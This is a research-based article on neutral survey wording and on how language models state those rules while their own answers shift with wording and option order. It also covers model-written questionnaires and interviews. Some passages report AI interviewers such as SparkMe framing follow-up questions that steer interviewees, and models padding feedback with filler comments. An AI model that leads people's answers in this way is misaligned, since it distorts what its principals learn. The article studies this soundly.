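# Language models that can state the rules of neutral question wording but shift their own answers with wording and option order

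## What is neutral question wording, and which abilities are being compared?

Neutral question wording means phrasing a survey question and its answer options so that neither pushes the respondent towards a particular answer. Survey researchers have been working out its rules since at least the 1940s, largely by asking two versions of a question and comparing the results. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, can recite these rules on request. They can also answer survey questions, but their answers sometimes change with the features the rules warn about.

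In a hypothetical example, a user asks a model why a pollster should vary the order of the answer options. The model correctly answers that people favour some options because of their position in the list, and that varying the order prevents this from benefiting any one option. The user then opens a new conversation and asks how important family is in life, with options from "very important" to "not important at all". The model picks "rather important". When the user reverses the list, the model picks "very important", which is now last.

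Option order can shift a model's answers. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models of the 2024 generation on 62 questions from the World Values Survey. Every model chose the option originally listed first more often when it was moved to the end. In *Maya a1* (2026), a newer model changed its answer on at most 2.4% of items when the options were rotated, but these were sorting tasks with right answers, not opinion questions.

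### The rules and the findings behind them

*Question Wording*, a guide for journalists from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), uses reliability as its standard for a question. A respondent who understood a reliable question would give the same answer if asked it again. Most of the guide's advice covers ways that questions fail to meet this standard.

A leading question is one whose wording suggests or presupposes a particular answer. The guide's example is "Do you support President Bush's decision to send additional troops to Iraq?", where the president's name lends authority to one side. Its neutral version is "Do you favor or oppose sending additional troops to Iraq?" One-sided information can also lead respondents. The guide describes a poll for the tobacco industry, which opposed the Texas attorney general, Dan Morales, because he was considering a suit against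 it. At first 42% of respondents wanted to re-elect him. After interviewers read out a series of slanted statements about his positions, support fell to 21%. Everyone heard the statements, so the poll had no comparison group, but other causes are unlikely to explain a fall by half within one interview. Single words can shift answers too. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* cites several experiments in which far more people supported expanding "assistance to the poor" than expanding "welfare".

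A double-barrelled question asks two things but accepts one answer. AAPOR gives the example "Did you vote in the 2004 and 2006 elections?" Someone who voted in both years or in only one might answer "yes". The case against such questions is more logical than experimental, since nobody can tell afterwards which part of the question an answer refers to. Pew Research Center adds that respondents also find them hard to answer.

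A balanced question mentions both sides, as in "Do you support or oppose military action?" rather than "Do you support military action?", and a balanced scale has the same number of options on each side. Balance matters partly because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire contains. Pew Research Center reports that this tendency is stronger among less educated and less informed people, and even stronger when an interviewer is present. It therefore recommends asking people to choose between two alternative statements rather than asking whether they agree or disagree with one.

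The evidence for offering a "don't know" option includes a poll question about a law that never existed. George Bishop, a researcher at the University of Cincinnati, asked people whether they favoured repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act". According to *Other problems with polls*, about a third gave an opinion for or against, but no more than 10% did so when they could say they had no opinion. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of a standard work on question wording recommends the option for pollsters who want informed opinion. Those who want people's first leanings may have reason to leave it out.

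Pollsters address the problem in the opening case with rotation, which means changing the order of the options between respondents. According to Pew Research Center, people who read a questionnaire themselves tend to choose options near the top of a list (a primacy effect), while people who hear the options over the telephone tend to choose later ones (a recency effect). Pollsters therefore shuffle the options for each respondent. If the options form a scale, such as "excellent" to "poor", shuffling would make no sense, so they reverse the scale for some of the sample instead. With either method, each person still leans towards some position in the list, but shuffling spreads those leanings evenly over the options so that the totals favour none of them.

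### Two split-ballot experiments

A wording effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is phrased when what it asks stays the same. Pollsters cannot detect one from the answers to a single version of a question, so they use a split-ballot experiment, which gives different versions to randomly chosen halves of a sample. Because the halves are chosen at random, a difference between their answers that is larger than sampling error must come from the version.

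Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* describes the best-known example, a 1941 test reported by Donald Rugg. Half of a sample answered "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and the other half answered the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Forbidding something and not allowing it are the same in practice, yet 75% would "not allow" the speeches and only 54% would "forbid" them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the asymmetry again in the 1970s and reported it in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*.

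Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's explanation, which was that the word "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, proposed a different mechanism and supported it with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. On their account, the gap comes from indifferent people, who want to endorse neither a ban nor the speeches and so answer "no" to both versions. Rugg's percentages are consistent with this. If 54% of the public want a ban, 25% want the speeches allowed and 21% are indifferent, the "forbid" version gets 54% yes and the "allow" version gets 75% no. This doesn't prove the account, because the same percentages would appear if a fifth of the public held a real opinion that the harsher verb reversed. It does show why neither 54% nor 75% can be treated as the true figure.

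The size of the asymmetry also varies by question. Frankovic lists a 1989 question from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, about whether an admitted communist should be free to make a speech. On that question, 34% would forbid the speech and 35% would not allow it. In the same survey, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. She considers double-digit differences the exception.

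The standard experiment on option order was part of the 1984 General Social Survey, and Krosnick and Alwin (1987) analysed it in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*. Interviewers showed respondents a card listing 13 desirable qualities in a child and asked for the three most desirable. Two-thirds of the sample saw the standard card, and one-third saw the same list in reverse order. After dropping incomplete answers, Krosnick and Alwin had 905 people in the larger group and 446 in the smaller. The table shows some of the results.

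| Quality | Place on standard card | Place on reversed card | Chosen, standard | Chosen, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 13 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3 | 11 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 5 | 9 | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Is responsible | 10 | 4 | 34.1% | 33.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 3 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 1 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

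Qualities near either end of the card did better when they were at the top than when they were at the bottom, while those in the middle barely changed. Honesty ranked first in both groups, but good manners fell from fifth place to eleventh, so the two groups' answers support different conclusions about what Americans wanted from their children.

Krosnick and Alwin explained the pattern mainly by satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on a good enough choice when finding the best one would take more effort. On a card of 13 qualities, nearly all of them attractive, a reader can stop at the first three that seem good enough. Early items also set the standard for later ones, and they get more thought because the reader's mind is still uncluttered. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, people should instead favor the last options, a recency effect, because each new option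 interrupts thought about the one before and the pause comes only after the last.

If satisficing causes the effect, people who find the task harder should show more of it. Krosnick and Alwin compared respondents who had low vocabulary scores and no education beyond high school with respondents who had been to college and scored well. All six qualities at the two ends of the card shifted significantly in the first group and only one did in the second, although part of that contrast reflects the different sizes of the groups. The allocation of cards was also not purely random. People who saw the standard card were better educated, which Krosnick and Alwin thought had probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

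Option order does not always matter this much. Krosnick and Alwin themselves note that many experiments looked for order effects and found none. Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992), in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, called the conditions for primacy and recency poorly specified and the findings apparently inconsistent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reviews the dispute and cites researchers who think that primacy makes little practical difference in self-completed questionnaires. Rotating the options is a low-effort precaution against an effect that is sometimes large and hard to predict.

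In both experiments, each respondent saw only one version. A parent who put good manners among the top three could not know whether the reversed card would have led to a different choice, and the answer itself doesn't show it. The effect exists only as a difference between two groups, or between what one person said and what the same person would have said on the other card. People can't learn that second answer by introspection. A survey methodologist filling in a colleague's questionnaire can't either, however much she knows about primacy.

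### Stating, diagnosing, writing and resisting

"Knowing the rules of neutral wording" can therefore mean several things, so it helps to distinguish four abilities. AAPOR's troops question can illustrate all four with one rule, that a question should not use a respected figure's authority to support one side.

Stating a rule means describing it when asked. For example, a user asks what makes a survey question leading, and the model replies that naming an authority on one side will tilt the answers. Survey textbooks contain this rule, so the model can answer by recalling it.

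Diagnosing means finding where a particular question breaks a rule of neutral wording. For example, given "Do you support President Bush's decision to send additional troops to Iraq?", the model has to identify the president's name as the fault. It also has to leave sound questions alone, because warning about leading language in every draft doesn't show which questions are faulty. Questionnaire pretesting, which means checking draft questions before a survey goes out, depends on this ability. In *ChatGPTest*, Olivos and Liu (2024) suggest using feedback from GPT models as an extra stage before testing with people.

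Writing means producing a question that follows the rule when the user asks only for a question about troop numbers and doesn't mention neutrality. Pew Research Center's staff know the rules well, yet its *Methods 101* (2018) warns that writing clear and neutral questions is "much more difficult than it might seem". A writer has to follow all the rules at once, and the everyday term for the subject may be the loaded one.

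A model resists if its own answer stays the same when a question breaks the rule. For example, it gives the same answer to the troops question with and without the president's name, asked in separate conversations. For a fair test, the two versions should differ in only one respect, but AAPOR's repair both removes the president and adds "or oppose". A cleaner comparison would pair "Do you favor or oppose President Bush's decision to send additional troops to Iraq?" with "Do you favor or oppose sending additional troops to Iraq?"

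The first three abilities each produce something a reader can inspect, such as a rule, a marked fault or a draft. A single answer can't show whether the model resisted the influence of wording or option order, for the same reason that the parent with the card could not detect the primacy effect. In the opening case, the model could state the rule, but its answer still shifted when the question broke that rule.

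### Rewordings that keep the meaning and rewordings that change it

Some changes of wording can reasonably change a person's answer because they change what the question asks. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but 43% did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A person can consistently favour a war with few casualties and oppose one with thousands, and a respondent who gave the same answer to both versions might have missed the added information.

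A 2005 Pew survey on assisted dying found 51% in favour of letting doctors give "terminally ill patients the means to end their lives" and 44% in favour of letting them assist such patients "in committing suicide". Pew treats these as two versions of a question about the same thing and attributes the seven-point difference to the wording. A useful test is whether someone with settled and consistent views could have good reason to answer the two versions differently. If so, the rewording has changed the meaning, and a shift in answers is not a fault.

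The test is not always conclusive. Even "forbid" and "not allow" are open to dispute, because "allow" can hint at approval. In *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, Holleman (1999) asked whether the difference in answers arises while people are finding their attitude or while they are fitting an existing attitude to "yes" or "no". In the second case, the wording changes how people report their opinion but not the opinion itself.

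Question pairs written for testing models raise the same difficulty. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pairs a question offering a choice between "more united" and "more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak" with one beginning "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now". The second version is leading, as intended, but it also lets someone who thinks nothing has changed answer "no", while the first has no option that fits that view. Some difference between a model's answers to the two versions would therefore be reasonable. Reversing a list of options is the cleanest manipulation available, because it leaves every word of the question and answers unchanged.

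These distinctions matter when an AI system writes questions for its principal, the person or organisation it acts for and whose answers it is meant to follow. Biased wording can bias the principal's answers, which the system then carries out as instructions. The principal will usually see only one version of each question, and so will have no second answer to compare with the first.

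## How well do language models state the rules, find faults and write questions?

Language models can state the rules of question wording even when nobody asks for them. Metheney and Yehle (2025), in *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, examined the feedback an ordinary ChatGPT user would get on a draft survey question. Their instructions to the model didn't mention leading questions, balance or option order. Yet in one comment on a question about the police and courts, ChatGPT said that putting "excellent" first might encourage respondents to think well of their performance, which is a suitable use of the rule about option order. ChatGPT attributed the effect to priming rather than satisficing, but reversing the scale for half the sample would be the right remedy in either case.

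Comments like this show that ChatGPT could state a rule, but not how reliably it did so, because Metheney and Yehle sorted the comments by topic and did not mark the explanations as right or wrong. Since a model can state a rule from memory, tests that require it to apply the rules to particular questions are more informative.

### Finding faults in published questions

Metheney and Yehle took 262 questions from three sources: a short Gallup survey of employee engagement, the World Values Survey, and the Local Governance Performance Index, which a Swedish institute ran in three countries in 2019. For each question, they asked two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for up to five features that could cause respondents to interpret it differently. They told each version that it was a survey design expert, told it that it was a linguist, or gave it no role, so each question got six reviews,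 each in a new chat. Human coders then matched each comment to one or more of 11 kinds of problem, or to none.

The table shows how often some of these problems came up. The first column of figures is for GPT-3.5 without a persona, and the second is the change when GPT-4 did the review.

| Problem | GPT-3.5 | Change with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading or biasing wording | 6% | +15 points |
| Sensitive or controversial topic | 7% | +14 points |
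| Long or awkward syntax | 5% | +8 points |
| Double-barrelled question | 9% | +6 points |
| Answer options | 18% | +3 points (not significant) |
| Unfair presumption about the respondent | 45% | +2 points (not significant) |

GPT-4 thus commented on leading or biasing wording in about 21% of reviews, and no other problem showed a larger difference between the two models. The category includes more than leading questions. It also covers options in an order that favours one of them, lists so long that people stop reading, and questions that people feel obliged to answer in a respectable way, such as "Would you like to help starving children?" Telling the model that it was a survey design expert did not reliably change how often it made these comments, but it increased comments on double-barrelled questions by 5 points and on answer options by 6.

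A model that flags more questions isn't necessarily a better reviewer. GPT-4 may have found faults that GPT-3.5 missed, or it may have flagged more whether or not there was a fault. An extreme case is the code for vague terms, which applied to 98% of reviews. Metheney and Yehle judged that they had defined it too broadly and drew no conclusions from it.

Some of ChatGPT's flags for leading wording had a real basis in the questions. It flagged World Values Survey questions for this 15 points more often than questions from the governance survey. Metheney and Yehle attribute the gap to the many items that ask how far people agree with a statement, such as "The only acceptable religion is my religion." Pew Research Center advises against that format because of acquiescence. Metheney and Yehle had expected the World Values Survey to draw fewer comments overall than the governance survey, because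 its organisers had had six earlier rounds to fix its questions, but it drew slightly more.

Other flags were mistaken. ChatGPT flagged one question for assuming that the respondent had no passport, because it had not been given the earlier question that filtered out passport holders. When asked why people might *interpret* a question differently, it often explained why they might *answer* it differently, for example because they worked in different industries. These off-task comments came late in its lists of five, at an average position of 4.2, and Metheney and Yehle suggest that the model produced them to fill the list. Comments on leading wording also came fairly late, at 3.7 on average, compared with 2.4 for double-barrelled questions, so some of GPT-4's extra flags for leading wording may also be filler.

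Metheney also applied the 11 codes to the questions herself. She and the models agreed on about 80% of the decisions about whether a question had a given problem. Only the models flagged a problem in about 15% of cases, and only she did in about 5%. Agreement of 80% is easy to reach because most questions don't have most of the problems. The models flagged an average of 2.69 of the 11 problems per question, or about a quarter. If the percentages cover all 11 codes, roughly three-fifths of the problems the models flagged were ones Metheney had not, and the models missed about a third of the ones she had. These estimates come from rounded figures, and they imply that a reviewer who passed every question without comment would have agreed with her about 85% of the time.

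These results don't show how many of the flags were wrong, because Metheney was a single coder and may have overlooked faults that ChatGPT found. To find out, researchers would need to give the models a mix of sound questions and questions with known faults, then count both the faults they caught and the false alarms. Metheney and Yehle collected comments on some "questionable questions", but they used them to refine their coding scheme and reported results only for the 262 published questions. They ran the experiment between September and December 2023, and newer models have since replaced the two they tested. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how asking for problems affects the feedback than of how well a 2026 model can tell a leading question from a neutral one.

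### Writing and revising questionnaires

A model that is good at finding faults should be able to improve its own drafts. Adhikari, Weber and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*. They had it write statements about trust in American political institutions for respondents to agree or disagree with. Their system added a summary of recent news and ten related questions from existing surveys to the drafting prompt.

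The next stage imitated a pretest. GPT-4o played 50 invented Americans with different backgrounds and opinions, while another copy of the model interviewed them about the draft and asked how they had reached their answers. A third copy read the transcripts, looked for problems such as double-barrelled, leading or biased questions, and rewrote ten statements. Adhikari and colleagues then asked 238 Americans with degrees in politics or related subjects, and 13 experts who worked with surveys, to rate the drafts and the revisions on five-point scales.

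Both the participants and the experts found the revisions less clear than the drafts. The clarity rating fell from 3.16 to 2.86 among the 238 participants and from 3.61 to 2.95 among the experts. The experts also rated the revisions more biased (3.13, up from 2.83). The participants found the revisions slightly more specific, but the experts did not.

| Draft | Revision |
|---|---|
| "The US Congress consistently demonstrates integrity in its decisions and actions." | "The US Congress consistently upholds ethical standards and transparency in its decision-making process." |
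| "The government's policies are effectively addressing the nation's key problems." | "Some government policies effectively address economic, healthcare, and educational challenges." |
| "I feel confident that the US Congress will address the pressing issues of today." | The opening became "I hold a cautious optimism that…" |

The new statement about integrity is double-barrelled, because a respondent might think Congress is ethical but secretive. The one about policies now covers three areas, and the added "some" makes it a claim that even a harsh critic of the government could accept. In the last pair, someone fully confident in Congress could reject the revision as too weak. One expert complained that the revised questions "ask about two things simultaneously", and another would have answered "yes" to some drafts and "no" to their revisions. GPT-4o introduced new double-barrelled questions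 while following instructions to look for them, which is direct evidence that a model can break a rule in its instructions when writing.

All five drafts that Adhikari and colleagues quote in the body of their paper are favorable to Congress or the government. The researchers chose the agree-or-disagree format, but a balanced set would also include critical statements. Without them, acquiescence will make people appear to trust Congress more than they do. The 238 participants rated the drafts at 3.50 for bias, on the biased side of the midpoint. That figure is hard to interpret, though, because many participants seem to have judged the statements by whether they agreed with them. One explained a choice by saying that the government clearly doesn't keep all its promises.

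Adhikari and colleagues conclude that models are already good at writing questions and may not need the extra pretest. Their American results support only part of this, because they compared model-written drafts with model-written revisions and included no questionnaire by a human author. The experts' preference for the drafts shows only that the drafts were better than the revisions. Earlier studies they cite, by Lei and colleagues and by Laraspata and colleagues, found that model-written questions tended to be broad and generic.

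Their second experiment did start from human-written questions, 30 of them from an American survey on climate change. They used the same simulated pretest, this time with invented South Africans, to adapt the questions for South Africa. GPT-4o proposed changes to only five. The 118 South African participants rated the changed questions slightly clearer (3.97, against 3.87 for the originals) and slightly less biased (2.51 against 2.58), but neither difference was statistically significant. They picked the new version as clearer in four of the five pairs.

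Even here, some of the changes went beyond clarity. GPT-4o changed a question about how often people discuss global warming with family and friends to ask how often they have "in-depth discussions". A participant called the phrase biasing. It also narrows the question, so fewer people with the same habits would say "often", and a researcher could no longer compare the answers with the American ones. Another original question asked what causes global warming, "assuming" that it is happening, and included an option for people who think it isn't. GPT-4o correctly pointed out that the option contradicts the assumption, but its revision dropped the option, leaving those people to choose between "don't know" and "other".

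The result in South Africa may have been better partly because the model made so few changes. Adhikari and colleagues stopped after one round of revision in both experiments, partly because models tend to keep suggesting changes as long as someone asks. ChatGPT's full lists of five problems in Metheney and Yehle's experiment suggest the same tendency. If a person reads the comments, a false alarm wastes a little of their time, but in an automated system it can lead to a sound question being replaced with a worse one.

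### Leading questions in AI interviews

Writing questions is harder for AI interviewers, because they have to do it during a conversation. Each follow-up has to build on what the person just said, and a summary of their answer can easily add a judgement or an assumption. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed work on interviewers that use speech in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* and called the research on the quality of model-written follow-ups inconclusive.

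In *SparkMe*, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) looked directly for leading questions. SparkMe is an interviewing system in which one language-model agent asks questions, another tracks the topics covered, and a third looks for promising follow-ups by simulating how the conversation might continue. They compared it with an earlier system, MimiTalk, by interviewing seventy people in seven professions about how they use AI at work, half with each system.

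They define a leading question as one that steers the answer by introducing new content, presupposing something, or implicitly evaluating what the person has said. They scored the questions with a "cleanness" rubric by Cairns-Lee and colleagues, which gives higher scores to questions that leave the content to the interviewee. The scorer, a language model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, put only two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's in the lowest category. The averages were 2.96 and 2.97 out of 3, so at most about 4% of either system's questions can have missed the top category.

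However, the top category was generous. Anugraha and colleagues merged the upper three of the rubric's five levels because their criteria were so similar, so a question got full marks if it reached the middle level. The lowest-scoring questions were also not obviously the most leading ones. One began with an evaluation, "It's great to hear you've had positive experiences with several AI platforms", but then asked, in a reasonably balanced way, whether AI had made the person's expertise more valuable or reduced the need for some skills.

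Human experts were less satisfied with SparkMe. Five researchers with experience of qualitative or human-centred work read 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them. They rated "participant authorship", meaning how far the interviewer avoided imposing its own assumptions and framing. MimiTalk scored 4.20 out of 5 and SparkMe 3.75. With only ten transcripts per system, that difference could be chance, but the experts' written comments also described MimiTalk's questions as shorter and more neutral. They said SparkMe's were sometimes long, in several parts, or "highly framed".

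SparkMe did better on following up what people said (4.00 against 2.95) and on drawing out detail (3.85 against 2.70), and both differences were significant. The two findings may be connected, because an interviewer that pursues each answer has to describe it first, which gives it more chances to lead people than an interviewer that keeps to its list of questions.

SparkMe's trials with simulated interviewees include an example of a leading question. A language model playing someone who works in law had said that AI errors sometimes prompted new ideas. SparkMe suggested thinking of AI as a "stress test" for the person's reasoning and asked how they "intentionally design" their use of it to get more such insights. The interviewee began its reply by describing AI as a "deliberate stress test", accepting both the metaphor and the assumption that the person used AI by design. A researcher who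 read only the answer would think the interviewee had volunteered the habit. A human interviewee might have objected to the question, but people often don't, which is why leading questions are a problem.

How often models flag leading questions also depends heavily on their instructions. GPT-4, asked for up to five problems, flagged about 21% of a set of questions that professionals had written and mostly used before. Anugraha and colleagues' scoring model, using a rubric with a generous top category, found almost nothing wrong with questions that two AI systems had improvised. The improvised questions are unlikely to have been that much more neutral than the professionals' questions, so neither rate should be treated as a measure of how many questions were leading.

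A comparison with human interviewers would at least show whether AI systems lead more than people do. SparkMe's user study had no human interviewers, but *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) included them. The researchers randomly assigned university students to a text-chat interview about seeking help with their studies, conducted by either an AI system or one of two trained but non-expert interviewers. Both the AI system and the human interviewers were told to avoid leading questions. The researchers analysed 41 interviews, but they rated the students' answers and did not check the questions for leading wording. The answers were almost always on topic in both groups, and the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference in how specific they were. These ratings don't show whether the questions were leading, because a leading question can also produce a specific,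 on-topic answer.

The experiment does show that an AI interviewer has more chances to ask leading questions. The AI system, which ran on a model with only 7 billion parameters, asked an average of 31 questions per interview, while the human interviewers asked 14 in roughly the same time. If the same share of questions were leading in both cases, a student would hear about twice as many leading questions from the AI.

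*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026), software from the same research group, limits this risk by restricting what the model may write. The researcher writes the main questions and can require the system to ask them word for word, so that the model composes only the follow-ups. This keeps the main questions comparable between interviews, but their neutrality still depends on the researcher, and the follow-ups are where the SparkMe experts saw the framing.

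### Predicting how people will react to a wording

Question writers need to know how other people will react to their wording, and the rules help only partly with this. A writer can learn from a rule that "forbid" and "allow" may get different results, but not whether the difference will be 21 points, as in Rugg's experiment, or one point, as in the 1989 question about a communist's speech. A writer who could predict the size of the difference would know which faults were worth fixing.

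Adhikari and colleagues' experiments partly test this ability. GPT-4o rewrote most of the statements about Congress because its simulated respondents had found them vague or ambiguous. In effect, it predicted that real people would find the new versions clearer, but the American participants and experts found them less clear. In South Africa, the same kind of prediction was right for four out of five questions, although the improvement was small. A model's account of what will confuse people is therefore useful as a suggestion, but it needs testing with people before anyone acts on it.

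The simulated respondents may be part of the problem. Some of them found the plain statement that Congress acts in citizens' best interests too general, and GPT-4o responded by adding qualifications. The experts wanted short sentences, and one thought the revised statements required too high a reading age. Adhikari and colleagues cite mixed evidence on simulated respondents. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3, given suitable background details, could reproduce the answers of demographic groups, while Wang and colleagues found that models can misrepresent groups and flatten the differences within them. In a feasibility check, Adhikari and colleagues repeated a 2016 pretest of questions about computer use at work, and their system detected problems in 5 of the 13 questions. That count alone doesn't show whether real respondents would have the same problems.

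SparkMe also predicts replies, simulating the next few turns of an interview to compare possible follow-up questions. Anugraha and colleagues stress that the simulated replies are not forecasts of what a particular person will say. In their tests, simulating more turns brought little benefit, partly because the longer simulations were noisy.

A pretest like GPT-4o's also can't detect wording effects, even with better simulation, because respondents see only one version of a question and nobody knows how they would have answered another. Their explanations of how they arrived at their answers can still reveal an unfamiliar word or an ambiguous phrase.

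A model's prediction of a wording effect is an estimate of how much answers will differ between two versions of a question. Checking it requires a split-ballot experiment on real people. One way to get the estimate is to give each version to half of a set of simulated respondents, which works only if models' own answers shift in the same direction as people's and by similar amounts. Another is to ask the model how many points the change in wording would shift the answers. Adhikari and colleagues used neither method, because they measured whether people liked a wording, not whether it changed their answers. Researchers who have real respondents can measure the effect directly instead of predicting it. For example, Gårdhus and colleagues' software can randomly assign people to versions of an interview that differ in the wording of particular questions.

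## How much do models' own answers change with wording and option order?

In 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether models' answers shift with wording in the same way as people's, using questions from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. They changed the questions in five ways known to affect people's answers: inviting agreement, swapping "allow" and "forbid", reversing the options, adding or removing a "don't know" option, and adding or removing a middle option. For comparison, they also introduced spelling mistakes, such as "tihnk" for "think", which earlier research had found did not change people's answers. This gave them 2,578 pairs of questions, and they put each version 50 times to nine models built on Meta's Llama 2 or OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

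No model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's on all five changes, and spelling mistakes significantly shifted every model's answers. Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but spelling mistakes still shifted its answers in three of the five groups of questions. People are easier to sway when they are unsure of their opinion, but the models were not easier to sway on the questions where their answers varied most.

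Training on human ratings, which helps turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, had mixed effects. The chat versions of Llama 2, which had this training, reacted less than the raw versions to the changes in wording but more to spelling mistakes. In 23 of the 29 comparisons where spelling mistakes shifted both versions' answers, the chat version's answers shifted more. If typos alone can shift a model's answers, a shift after a leading phrase may have little to do with the phrase being leading.

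Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that the letter attached to an answer can influence whether a model chooses it. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts such as sex, income and health insurance. For each question, they measured the probability that the model gave to each answer letter, with the answers in many different orders. The letters stayed in place while the answers moved, so "A" stood for each answer equally often. A model whose answers depended only on content would choose "A" half the time on a question with two answers and a third of the time on one with three.

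Every model departed substantially from that share. Many models with a few billion parameters or fewer nearly always chose the same letter, whatever answer it stood for. The preference for "A" remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also varied where the letter appeared in the list, so it was partly a preference for the letter itself. This letter preference differs from human primacy, which depends on reading order.

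The raw models' answers were close to an even split when averaged over the different orders, even for questions such as whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer "no". But a model has no sex, income or insurance, so an even split is a defensible response to such questions and is little evidence of whether its opinions are stable. Later studies have used three kinds of question that a model can more sensibly answer: opinion questions, risky choices and questions with a right answer.

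### Opinions and preferences

Rupprecht and colleagues asked nine models 62 World Values Survey questions about topics such as trust, democracy and what is morally justifiable. They asked each model every question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of 11 altered forms, for a total of 167,400 interviews. The alterations included reversed options, synonyms, paraphrases, typos, a missing "don't know" option and an added plea not to refuse. The models had to reply with only the label of one option.

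To compare the 25 answers to an altered question with the 25 answers to the original, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In one common form it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

where *Q(i)* is the share of answers that went to option *i* in the original and *P(i)* is its share in the altered version. Suppose that a model answers "very important" 20 times and "rather important" five times, and that after a reversal the counts are 15 and 10. The divergence is then about 0.10 (using natural logarithms). It is zero only if every option gets exactly the same share both times, and Rupprecht and colleagues counted a model as fully robust on a question only in that case. The table shows the percentage of questions that met this standard for three of the alterations.

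| Model | Options reversed | "Don't know" removed | Plea added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 76% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 81% | 74% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 53% | 81% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 73% | 82% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32% | 48% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 11% | 11% |

Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust. The Llama results fit this, but Mistral 7B did as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro on reversal and better than a Llama model ten times its size.

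The standard is also very strict, because one different answer out of 25 fails it. A model that splits its answers evenly between two options would give identical counts in two batches of 25 only about 11% of the time, even if the question stayed the same. The smaller models' answers did vary more. Rupprecht and colleagues ran only one batch of each original question, so the table can't separate the effect of an alteration from ordinary variation. The lowest scores therefore probably overstate the effect of reversal. A high score like Gemini's is still good evidence that the model answers those questions consistently.

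The shift towards the last option is better supported, since random variation would not move all nine models in the same direction. When the first option was moved to the end, choices of it rose by under 30% in four models and by at least 82% in the other five. The increase was more than twentyfold for Llama 3.1 8B, partly because it had rarely chosen those options before. Each option kept its number when it moved, so a preference for a label, like the one for "A", can't explain the result.

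Rupprecht and colleagues call this a recency bias, by analogy with people who hear a list read aloud. In their example, "don't know" came last in the original list and first in the reversed one. The experiment shows what happened when an option moved from the top to the bottom, so the models may have been avoiding the first option rather than favouring the last.

Paraphrasing a question changed most models' answers more than replacing single words with synonyms. Combining a paraphrase with reversed options changed answers the most for eight of the nine models. Answers were also usually less stable on longer scales. On scales with 11 options, every model except the smallest chose the middle option significantly more often than any other. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote the paraphrases and the researchers checked them by hand, but some may still have changed the meaning slightly.

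Like opinions, preferences have no right answer. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested models' preferences by telling them to choose between two hotel rooms for a user. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and various extras. After 240 choices, the researchers swapped the two rooms in every pair and asked again. From the answers, they estimated how much weight a model gave to each feature, along with a constant for being listed second, which would be zero if position didn't matter.

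Llama 3.3 70B was biased against the room listed second. Reusens and colleagues convert the weights for features into Hong Kong dollars, and the same conversion puts Llama's penalty for the second room at roughly HK$960 a night, when the rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200. The penalty for the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro is only about HK$100. GPT-4o had no significant preference for either position in the first run but did in the second. All three models gave the features similar weights after the swap, so position changed some close choices but left the preferences largely intact.

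Reusens and colleagues also tested four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which did much worse and consistently chose the first room whatever it offered. On the World Values Survey questions, however, Llama 3.1 8B had shown the largest shift towards the end of the list. The direction of a position effect can therefore depend on the format of the question, and correcting for a known "last-option bias" could increase bias on a different task.

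Wording also mattered in the hotel choices. When Reusens and colleagues cut a phrase saying that the hotel club offered breakfast and evening cocktails, the amount that Llama 3.3 70B would pay for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. The cut removed information as well as changing the wording, so even a consistent traveller could reasonably pay less. Still, the result suggests that a hotel could gain an advantage by describing its extras at length.

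### Risky choices

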